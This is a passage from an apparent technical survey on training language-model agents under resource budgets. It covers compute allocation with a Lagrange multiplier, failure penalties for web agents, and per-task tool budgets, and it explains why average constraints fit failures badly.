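Researchers now also train language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, under limits on the resources they use. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a small network decides how much computation to use at each stage of a long task while the language model stays fixed. The network maximizes the expected score under a limit on expected computation, with a Lagrange multiplier setting the penalty for each unit of computation. For agents that navigate websites, *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines budgets for requests and delays with penalties for failure.

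An average limit works well for computation, because compute saved on easy tasks can be used on hard ones. It is a poor way to limit failures, because flawless work on nine websites does not recover an order lost on a tenth.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives each task its own budget for paid tools. An answer scores zero if total spending exceeds the budget. A learned model of the tools guides the agent's choices without changing the agent's parameters. Staying within budget on some tasks cannot offset overspending on another, but a risky plan can still have the higher average score. A plan that scores 1 when it stays within budget but overspends one time in ten averages 0.9, more than a plan that never overspends and scores 0.8. As under a chance constraint, a large overspend is penalized no more than a small one.
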